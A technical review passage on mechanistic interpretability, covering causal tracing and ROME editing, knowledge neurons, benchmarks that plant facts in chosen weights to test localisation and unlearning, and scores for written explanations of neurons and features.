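ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact by rewriting one matrix in one feed-forward block. Such a block has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. ROME treats the numbers that enter the second matrix, $W$, as a key that identifies the subject, and the output of $W$ as a value that holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random lead-ins, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without much affecting how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix to

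$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

so that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer produces on Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts small.

ROME worked well in 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each of which inserted a false fact, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one 100 per cent of the time on the original prompt and 96.4 per cent of the time on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

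When the researchers varied the layer they edited, edits generalized best around layer 18, inside the region causal tracing had identified. They took this match as confirmation that these blocks store facts. However, they also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can store the fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

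### A test on 652 facts

The results of tracing and editing matched when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether they also matched for individual facts. If so, an edit to layer 6 should work better on a fact traced to layer 6 than on one traced to layer 17.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and used ROME to replace each one with a false one, editing at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. They used the highest value at any token as the tracing effect for each layer.

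At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Edits were slightly less successful on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict edit success across all the layers. The share of variation explained, $R^2$, was 0.947 with only the choice of layer as a predictor, 0.016 with only the tracing effect, and 0.948 with both. The tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction once the layer that ROME edited is known.

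ROME hardly ever failed, with an average score of 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. No metric could predict much about differences so small, and the 0.947 presumably reflects mainly how badly edits to the last layer worked.

But the result doesn't depend on this ceiling. When the researchers scored ROME on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation, so tracing could have explained much of the rest. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 30.3 per cent. The findings were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

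### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a falsehood is a different task from recalling a truth, so Hase and colleagues tried edits closer to what causal tracing does. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located, the original edit makes the model answer "Sweden". One variant makes the model repeat its answer from the corrupted run. Fact Erasure makes "Spain" less likely, and Fact Amplification makes it more likely. Fact Forcing adds noise to the university's name, of the same kind used in causal tracing, then trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

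The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or of five adjacent layers. The table gives $R^2$ for some of the combinations:

| Edit | Method | Layer only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Fact Erasure | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.697 | 0.724 |
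| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |
| Fact Forcing | ROME | 0.422 | 0.425 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect that knowing where a fact is stored would help with removing it. A relation between tracing and editing reappeared for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about another 3 per cent of the variation. Hase and colleagues attribute this relation to the noisy input, because in the other variants it made little difference to change the target answer or whether the edit raised or lowered its probability.

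This makes sense if causal tracing measures where a clean signal can repair a damaged run, since an edit in Fact Forcing has to make the same repair. But the relation is weak, and nearly absent with ROME.

### Two readings

One reading of these results is that causal tracing fails to find where GPT-J stores its facts. If edits work best where a fact is stored, accurate tracing would predict which edits succeed, but the tracing results don't predict this.

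Hase and colleagues prefer a different interpretation, in which edits don't have to work best where the fact is stored. Tracing would then measure where information passes during recall, while edit success would measure where changing the weights can alter the answer. In the imagined network, for example, a researcher could rewrite layer 3 to cancel "Seattle" and add "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up, and the edit would succeed even though layer 3 never stored the fact.

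Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* claimed that layers can be reordered with little effect, which would make the suggestion less surprising. Both papers cite the same 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues for their opposite claims about reordering.

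*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the idea that an edit overrides the old fact. It applies the logit lens to each layer of GPT-2 XL on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, "South", for South Africa, became the leading candidate at layer 42. After ROME had changed layer 17 to make the birthplace Germany, "Germany" became the leading candidate at layer 24. The model evidently processed the new fact differently from the one it had learned in training. However, this is a single example, and an unusually early signal isn't very surprising because ROME computes its value specifically to produce the new answer.

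On either reading, tracing a particular fact is a poor way to choose which layer to edit, so causal tracing lacks criterion validity for that purpose. The second reading still allows tracing to be a valid measure of recall. But if edit success is the wrong criterion for storage, the original match between edits and traces no longer confirms that the middle layers store facts, because researchers can't count edits as evidence only when they agree with the traces.

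### What a successful edit shows

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, using the TruthfulQA benchmark. An existing method trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts those heads' activations towards their average for true answers. Shifting the chosen heads' activations made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

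The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the shift, so a head with a poor probe will probably also get a poor shift. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, and it often worked just as well at the random heads.

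They then edited single heads, picking 24 at random. For five of these, editing that head alone matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Since several heads did equally well, a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

Location still made some difference, because the other 19 heads did worse. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that many parts of a model might influence, so a single fact could behave differently. But the experiment shows that an edit needs an equally well-optimised edit somewhere else as its null baseline. The work on GPT-J comes close to providing this baseline for single facts, and ROME succeeded almost everywhere.

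Localisation could also help with unlearning, which aims to remove some knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. If researchers knew which weights held the unwanted knowledge, they could leave the others alone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three localisation methods on two models that had learned facts about fictitious authors. Each method picked the 10 per cent of feed-forward value vectors (the contributions that individual neurons add to the residual stream) that seemed most relevant to the facts. In both models, unlearning in a random 10 per cent balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods did. For OLMo2-7B, the random choice scored 0.582 and the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. For Llama-3.1-8B, the random choice scored 0.529 and the best method 0.525.

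Lee and colleagues also tested unlearning without relying on the three methods, which might have picked the wrong weights. They confined the facts to weights they had chosen beforehand, and unlearning there was still not significantly better than unlearning elsewhere (every p-value was above 0.3). Five repetitions per comparison are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result supports the second reading of the GPT-J experiments, because edit success did not identify the storage site even when the researchers knew it.

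*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), by contrast, notes reports from applications of editing and unlearning that localised changes do far better than random ones. It suggests this is because factual knowledge depends mainly on feed-forward blocks, whose roles are relatively stable during further training. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues also worked with facts and feed-forward weights. They warn that earlier studies often compared methods at a single point in the unlearning process, when one method may have caused more forgetting and another more retention. Differences in scoring may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

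An edit can also change the answer without removing the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises the concern that editing the parts that most affect the output might not prevent someone from extracting the fact in another way. It therefore also selects feed-forward layers for their role in looking up the fact.

Researchers still use edits to search for knowledge. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited Gemma-2-2B to give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, then looked for features whose role had changed. The features came from a network that imitates the feed-forward blocks and is related to the sparse autoencoder. To test the method, they made 24 such edits and, in the unedited model, changed the activations of the features the method selected.

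Activating the features associated with the new answer raised its score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features ranked only by their influence on the answer. The two selections were about equally good at suppressing the old answer, reducing its score by 42.4 and 41.3. After a filter removed features that had changed no more than features do on unrelated prompts, the influence ranking gave the larger reduction, 35.3 compared with 24.8. Using the edit therefore helped find features that produce the new answer, but it was no better than the influence ranking for finding those that produce the old one.

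### Single prompts and averages

Causal tracing also has a problem that doesn't depend on editing. The weights stay the same when someone rewords a prompt, so a measure of where they store a fact should stay roughly the same too. Benz and colleagues traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings:

| Wording | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
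| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

This is a case study of a handful of prompts, and Benz and colleagues say a larger investigation is needed. They also found that results for different wordings tended to fall in the same region of the model. Since tracing often restores up to ten layers at once, a shift of four layers may be within the method's normal imprecision. The model may also have several copies of a fact, with different wordings drawing on different copies. But ROME edits a single layer, and for the Eiffel Tower the choice of layer would depend on which sentence the researcher happened to trace.

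The number of layers restored at once also affects where the peak falls. Hase and colleagues explain that, with a window of ten layers, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it. The result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage. With smaller windows, many of the peaks at layer 5 move towards layer 1.

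Causal tracing results are steadier when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, two models that start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. As in GPT-style models, the main effect was in the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject. When Park and Jo divided the facts into thirds by the model's confidence in the right answer, the peak stayed in the same place, but its height changed, from 17.7 per cent recovery for LLaDA's least confident third to 31.0 per cent for its most confident.

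Park and Jo also edited four adjacent layers at a time and compared the edits' success rates with the average tracing effects for the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers even though the tracing effects there were weaker.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the −0.13 from GPT-J, because Hase and colleagues compared different facts at one layer, whereas Park and Jo compared different layers after averaging over facts. If tracing effects and edit success both peak at layer 6 on average, the correlation across layers could be high even if facts with strong traces at layer 6 were no easier to edit there than facts with weak ones. The 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring groups of layers overlap, which smooths both curves. Tracing may therefore help find a promising region of a model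 without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact. In Dream, tracing was a poor guide even to the region, and Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out.

Causal tracing does not always identify the best token to edit, although the choice of token had seemed a more secure contribution. Hase and colleagues credit the method with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But in DiffuGPT, a smaller model that Park and Jo tested, tracing effects were strongest at the subject's first token, where edits succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent at the last.

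Park and Jo argue that the low correlation in Dream doesn't mean that tracing gave the wrong location for recall. They repeated the localisation with two other methods, one that estimates each block's influence from gradients and one that sets blocks' outputs to zero. The results of both agreed closely with tracing across layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 in the two main models.

That is good convergent evidence about which blocks affect the answer during recall, but weaker evidence about storage, since all three methods measure effects on the output and could share the same error. *LACUNA* (2026) similarly objects that judging one localisation method by another measures only whether they agree. It instead fixes where a model will store certain facts before the model learns them.

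## Facts planted in chosen weights

Checking one localisation method against another is circular unless researchers have an independent record of where the network keeps the fact.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known method for assigning facts to neurons comes close to this circle even when researchers use it alone. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the neurons in its feed-forward blocks that produced the answer. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

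$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=\bar w_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to a given value. For each wording of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored above 20 per cent of the highest score. They called the neurons that passed for most wordings the fact's "knowledge neurons".

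Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by 1.5 per cent. Dai and colleagues took this as evidence that their method works, but the method selects neurons for having a large effect when zeroed. Its score integrates a derivative, so it equals $P(\bar w_i)-P(0)$, the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero. The experiment establishes that BERT's answer depends on these neurons, but not that they store the fact.

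The researchers adjusted the required share of wordings until the method found an average of between two and five neurons per fact for each relation. The overall average of 4.13 therefore doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts.

### Writing a sentence into known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, broke the circle by deciding where a model would store something before it learned it. Their injection benchmark works as follows:

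1. Take a sentence the model can't have seen. They used 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text.
2. Choose a random 1 per cent (or 0.1 per cent) of the feed-forward value vectors across all layers. Each vector belongs to one neuron.
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence, leaving every other weight unchanged, until the loss is below 0.05. At that point the model gives each correct next token a probability of about 95 per cent on average.
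4. Have a localisation method pick a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, and calculate its recall, the percentage of the chosen neurons that it found.

For each sentence, they started again from the original model and chose a new random set of vectors. The changes are fully known, since putting the old vectors back would restore the original model exactly.

They tested five methods:

- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
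- **Zero-Out** switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- **Integrated gradients** is the knowledge-neuron score, except that all the neurons in a layer go from zero to their normal values together.
- **Slimming** comes from research on shrinking networks. It learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each neuron, keeping the sentence predictable while making the multipliers as small as possible in total. The neurons with the largest multipliers are its answer.
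- **Hard Concrete** does the same but pushes each multiplier towards either 0 or 1.

The table gives the recall in two of the four models when each method picked as many neurons as the researchers had trained:

| Method | GPT2-XL, 1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 1% trained | GPT2-XL, 0.1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 36.8 | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 19.3 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 48.5 |
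| Zero-Out | 4.1 | not run | 14.3 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Zero-Out would have taken about eight and a half hours per sentence on Pythia-6.9B.)

Every method beat chance, but with 1 per cent of the vectors trained, integrated gradients missed about 96 per cent of the right neurons in GPT2-XL, and Zero-Out did no better. The two methods measure almost the same thing, so using each to check the other would probably have made both look quite convincing.

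Picking more neurons raises recall but lowers precision. With 0.1 per cent of the vectors in Pythia-6.9B trained, Hard Concrete could pick five times as many neurons as had been trained. It found 82.3 per cent of the trained ones, but only about one in six of its picks was correct.

Low recall doesn't always mean that a method has failed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not need every vector they trained, in which case a method should leave out the unused ones. Recall is higher when fewer vectors are trained, which fits this explanation, since the model is then more likely to need all of them.

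The frozen neurons also help to produce the sentence. The definition of the Gamma variant contains the phrase "also known as", which the model could already write before the injection. A method that picks the neurons behind this phrase correctly identifies neurons the model uses, but the benchmark counts them as errors because they don't store anything new. This is a strength of the benchmark, because ablation and causal tracing have trouble distinguishing neurons that store the new fact from neurons that only help to produce the sentence.

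### Deleting what a model has memorised

A model might store an injected sentence differently from one it learned during its original training. Chang and colleagues therefore added a deletion benchmark, using passages that models already knew almost word for word. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, including poems, software licences and a journalist's contact details. For each passage, they switched off the neurons a method had picked and checked how much of the passage the model could still predict.

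They argue that switching neurons off tests localisation better than editing does, because it is much cruder and works only if the neurons are the right ones.

In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons picked by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for random neurons. Switching off Hard Concrete's neurons also lowered accuracy on the other memorised passages by 14.7 points. The neurons picked by integrated gradients had smaller effects when switched off, lowering accuracy by 32.3 points on the target passage and 4.9 points on the others.

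Deleting one passage tended to damage related ones. In GPT2-XL, deleting one mailing address damaged others, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete can't separate related passages or the model uses some of the same neurons for them, perhaps because they appeared on the same web pages. If the neurons are shared, no method could find a set that belongs to only one passage.

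Chang and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, with Hard Concrete first, Slimming second and Activations last, but the agreement is looser at the bottom of the ranking. When they trained 0.1 per cent of the vectors and let each method pick 0.5 per cent of the neurons, Activations beat integrated gradients in three of the four models. In Pythia-6.9B, Activations found 59.5 per cent of the trained neurons, against 39.6 per cent for integrated gradients, yet it did worse on deletion. A researcher could therefore choose a different method depending on the benchmark. This is perhaps to be expected, since deletion tests what the model uses, while injection tests where it stores something.

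### Invented people in masked weights

*LACUNA*, which was built to test unlearning, plants facts on a larger scale and in a more natural way. The facts are personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. The researchers divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks from the selection.

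They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of the profiles, questions about them and ordinary text. When a batch concerned someone in group 3, for example, they updated only the weights in group 3's mask. For ordinary text, they updated all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) had developed this way of controlling which data change which part of a network.

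The profiles appear as encyclopedia-style articles, forum posts, reviews and other kinds of text, so the models have to learn a person's email address in many contexts. This is closer to knowing a fact, in the ordinary sense, than reciting one definition is. The masks also select individual weights, whereas Chang and colleagues selected whole vectors.

To test an unlearning method, the researchers used it to try to remove the details of people in three of the groups and keep those of people in the other three. They then scored every weight by how much the method had changed it, or by how far the change reversed what the model had learned. The localisation AUROC measures how well these scores separate the weights in the three forgotten groups' masks from all the others. For each method, the researchers reported the best result from several ways of scoring the weights.

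The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle column is the percentage of the tokens in the unwanted addresses that the model still got right:

| Method | Tokens still right (%) | Localisation AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit builds on ROME, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the whole model against the unwanted answers. The researchers created OracleGrad for comparison. They gave it the true masks and let it change only the weights inside them, so its high AUROC is largely guaranteed. That score is a useful check on the measure, but it is not evidence that anyone can find the weights without the masks.

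SimNPO removed most of the email addresses while spreading its changes almost evenly over the right and wrong weights. The results were similar for the other personal details and in the larger model, where its AUROC was between 0.512 and 0.516. Like the editing experiments on GPT-J, this suggests that a method can change a model's answer without finding the stored fact.

### What the localisation score measures

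The AUROC in *LACUNA* measures where a method edits the network, not how well a method reads a layer. SimNPO has no step for locating facts, so a score near 0.5 can't mean that it failed to locate them. An unlearning method could even identify the right weights but change others because that was easier. To evaluate integrated gradients, for example, a researcher would have to rank the weights by attribution score and calculate the ranking's AUROC against the masks. The released models and masks make this possible.

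Even then, the test couldn't assess claims about layers. The researchers scattered each mask at random, so every eligible layer contains about the same share of masked weights. A method that picks whole layers, as causal tracing does, would score about 0.5 no matter how good it was. The value vectors that Chang and colleagues trained are spread across the layers in the same way. Both benchmarks can test whether a method finds the right neurons or weights, but not whether the middle layers of GPT-J store facts about landmarks. To test claims about layers, researchers would need to plant some facts in early layers and others in late ones.

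AlphaEdit's 0.500 is partly a result of this design, because AlphaEdit edits only five early-to-middle layers. But the researchers also checked its precision within the components it edits and found no improvement.

They also argue that precise unlearning is more thorough. To test this, they trained each model further on other people's personal details and then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten email address. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses. But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model despite a chance-level AUROC of 0.500.

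OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its training objective, so its success may not come only from knowing the masks. A fairer control would use the same objective on the same number of randomly chosen weights. Lee and colleagues came closer to this comparison when they planted facts in chosen weights, and they found no significant advantage to unlearning in those weights.

### Do the facts stay in their masks?

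In the injection benchmark, every weight outside the chosen vectors stays frozen, so the new sentence can't spread to other weights. *LACUNA* gives up this guarantee to train more naturally. More than half of its training text is ordinary and updates all the weights, including those outside the masks.

The ordinary text presumably doesn't mention the invented people, so there is no obvious reason why training on it would copy their email addresses into other weights. But the rest of the network can adapt to what the masked weights do. After enough training, an address might depend on masked and unmasked weights together, and the mask would then be only part of the right answer.

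Resetting the masked weights to their earlier values would be a direct check, because the addresses should then disappear. OracleGrad removed nearly all of each address by changing only masked weights, but this is weaker evidence because an edit in the wrong place can also suppress an answer.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct check in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, directing what it learned from biology articles into a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and then set those parts to zero. If the rest of the network had kept a hidden copy of the biology, the model should have relearned it quickly. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its normal performance on the subject, as did a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or environment. A model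 from which a standard unlearning method had removed the biology needed only 13 million.

They also measured leakage directly, in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine Spanish to the designated weights but left some Spanish stories unlabelled, which could therefore update every weight. The unlabelled stories still changed mainly the designated weights, and leakage into the rest fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. It seems that once some weights specialise in a subject, further training on it tends to change mainly those weights.

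This is encouraging for *LACUNA*, but the methods differ in an important way. Shilov and colleagues switched off the designated weights whenever the model trained on text labelled as ordinary, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. *LACUNA* has no such step. Its masks also consist of scattered individual weights instead of whole heads and neurons, and a person's phone number is much less information to contain than biology or Spanish. The masks are probably a good guide to where the facts are, but we can't assume they are exact.

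### Are ordinary facts in one place?

Planting a fact in chosen weights can show whether a method finds a known storage site, but not that facts learned in ordinary training have such a site.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that knowledge neurons store knowledge. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones the method finds for facts, and they scored in the same range on the method's measures of concentration.

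Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons respond to which words tend to occur together. The effects were also too small to matter much, since zeroing the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form across the grammar tests. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which the same kind of edit, applied to facts, succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the data.

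ROME succeeded much more often, but its edits could fail when the sentence was reversed. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

Some of this disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. If knowing a fact requires consistent answers when someone reverses the question or uses a synonym, an association that works in only one direction doesn't qualify. Such an association is still information, and the injection benchmark shows that a small set of feed-forward vectors can store it. The grammar result weakens the method more than the idea that facts are localised. A procedure that adjusts its threshold until it has a handful of neurons will find a handful for almost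 anything, so finding only a few neurons for a fact is not evidence that facts are special.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. They scored each fact by

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for at least one wording}}.$$

If one wording gives neurons A, B, C and D and another gives D, E, F and G, the score is 1/7, or 0.14. In LLaMA3-8B, three localisation methods all classified 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent, and these facts scored 0.03 on average. Even the facts they classified as consistent averaged less than 0.2.

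Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they erased the neurons. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts, the neurons are specific to the question rather than the fact.

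However, the low consistency could come from the methods. All three are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the inconsistency is real. Suppose a fact is stored in 100 neurons and a method picks 100 for each wording, of which 13 are right. That is about the recall of integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B with 1 per cent of the vectors trained. If the method's errors were independent across wordings, two wordings would share fewer than two neurons on average, and the consistency score would be about 0.01 even though the fact had a single fixed location. Real errors wouldn't be this independent, and the models and tasks differ. Still, the calculation shows why a consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the method is.

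Another possible explanation is that the identified neurons process the wording of the question rather than store the fact. In the imagined six-layer network, layer 2 could hold the only copy of the Space Needle's location while different neurons in layers 5 and 6 handled different wordings. A method based on effects on the output would identify a different set of those later neurons for each wording. Planting a fact in known weights and asking about it in several wordings would help separate these explanations, because the storage site would be the same for every wording.

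Other evidence suggests that memorised text is spread across layers to some extent. Chang and colleagues compared switching off about 300 neurons across the layers of GPT2-XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading the deletions damaged the target passage more than confining them to any one layer except the first, where the deletions also badly damaged other passages. A passage of dozens of tokens might need many layers even if a single fact doesn't.

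In *LACUNA*, neither model memorised the profiles to a usable degree when each mask covered 1 or 2 per cent of the eligible weights. Even at 5 per cent, the models learned fewer details than they did with every weight available. This may mean that a model trained without masks would spread such facts across more weights, or only that a small, random set of weights is hard to train. The researchers accept that dense models may not store memories in very localised form.

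## Scores for written explanations of neurons and features

The knowledge-neuron method starts from a fact and looks for the neurons responsible for it. Researchers also work in the opposite direction, starting from a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent and writing a short description of what activates it, such as "days of the week". An explanation score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron or latent is active.

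A high score can be good evidence that a written explanation is accurate without being evidence that the network has learned the thing it describes. People tend to take a high score to mean both.

### From activations to a score

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, explained neurons in image classifiers. It used pictures in which people had labelled the pixels that belong to a lamp, a dog and so on. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe its score as the overlap between a neuron's activity and a label:

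$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the label applies}}{\text{pixels where the neuron is active or the label applies}}.$$

If a neuron is active over 100 pixels, the "lamp" label covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both regions, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the labels with a language model. They used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, as follows:

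1. Run the network on a large collection of text and save the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation at each token, and have it write an explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

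If $a_{st}$ is the real activation at token $t$ of passage $s$ and $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, the score is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations.

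Later systems still use this approach. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores its explanations by this correlation. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) list several others that follow the same steps, and warn that the results depend on the prompt, the choice of passages and the model that writes the explanations.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, in which a language model judge answers yes or no.

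*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows how fuzzing works. One latent was active on the word "papers", and its explanation was that this word often refers to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. A positive fuzzing item is a passage with the latent's active tokens marked, such as "coated into abrasive «papers»". A negative item is a passage on which the latent is inactive, with other tokens marked, such as "help you to «choose»". The judge reads the explanation and decides whether the marked tokens fit it. It should answer yes to the first item and no to the second. It would probably get both right even though the explanation is partly wrong, since abrasive paper isn't a written document.

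In detection, the judge sees the same passages without the marks and decides whether any token in them fits the explanation.

The usual score for these tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on positive items and its accuracy on negative ones. With 20 positive items and 5 negative ones, a judge that accepts 16 of the positives and rejects 4 of the negatives scores (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. A judge that always answers yes scores 0.5. Some studies, including the one by Heap and colleagues, report AUROC instead.

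### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

A useful score should be lower for a wrong explanation than for the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues use pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo to show how a score can fail this test. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three, so the right explanation is "pet". Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of the pictures fitting the explanation that activate the neuron.

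| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on all pets and nothing else, the explanations "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because both cover every input that activates the neuron. "Pet" and "dog" have the same precision, because the neuron activates on every input that either describes. Researchers often check an explanation by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so it favours explanations that are too broad.

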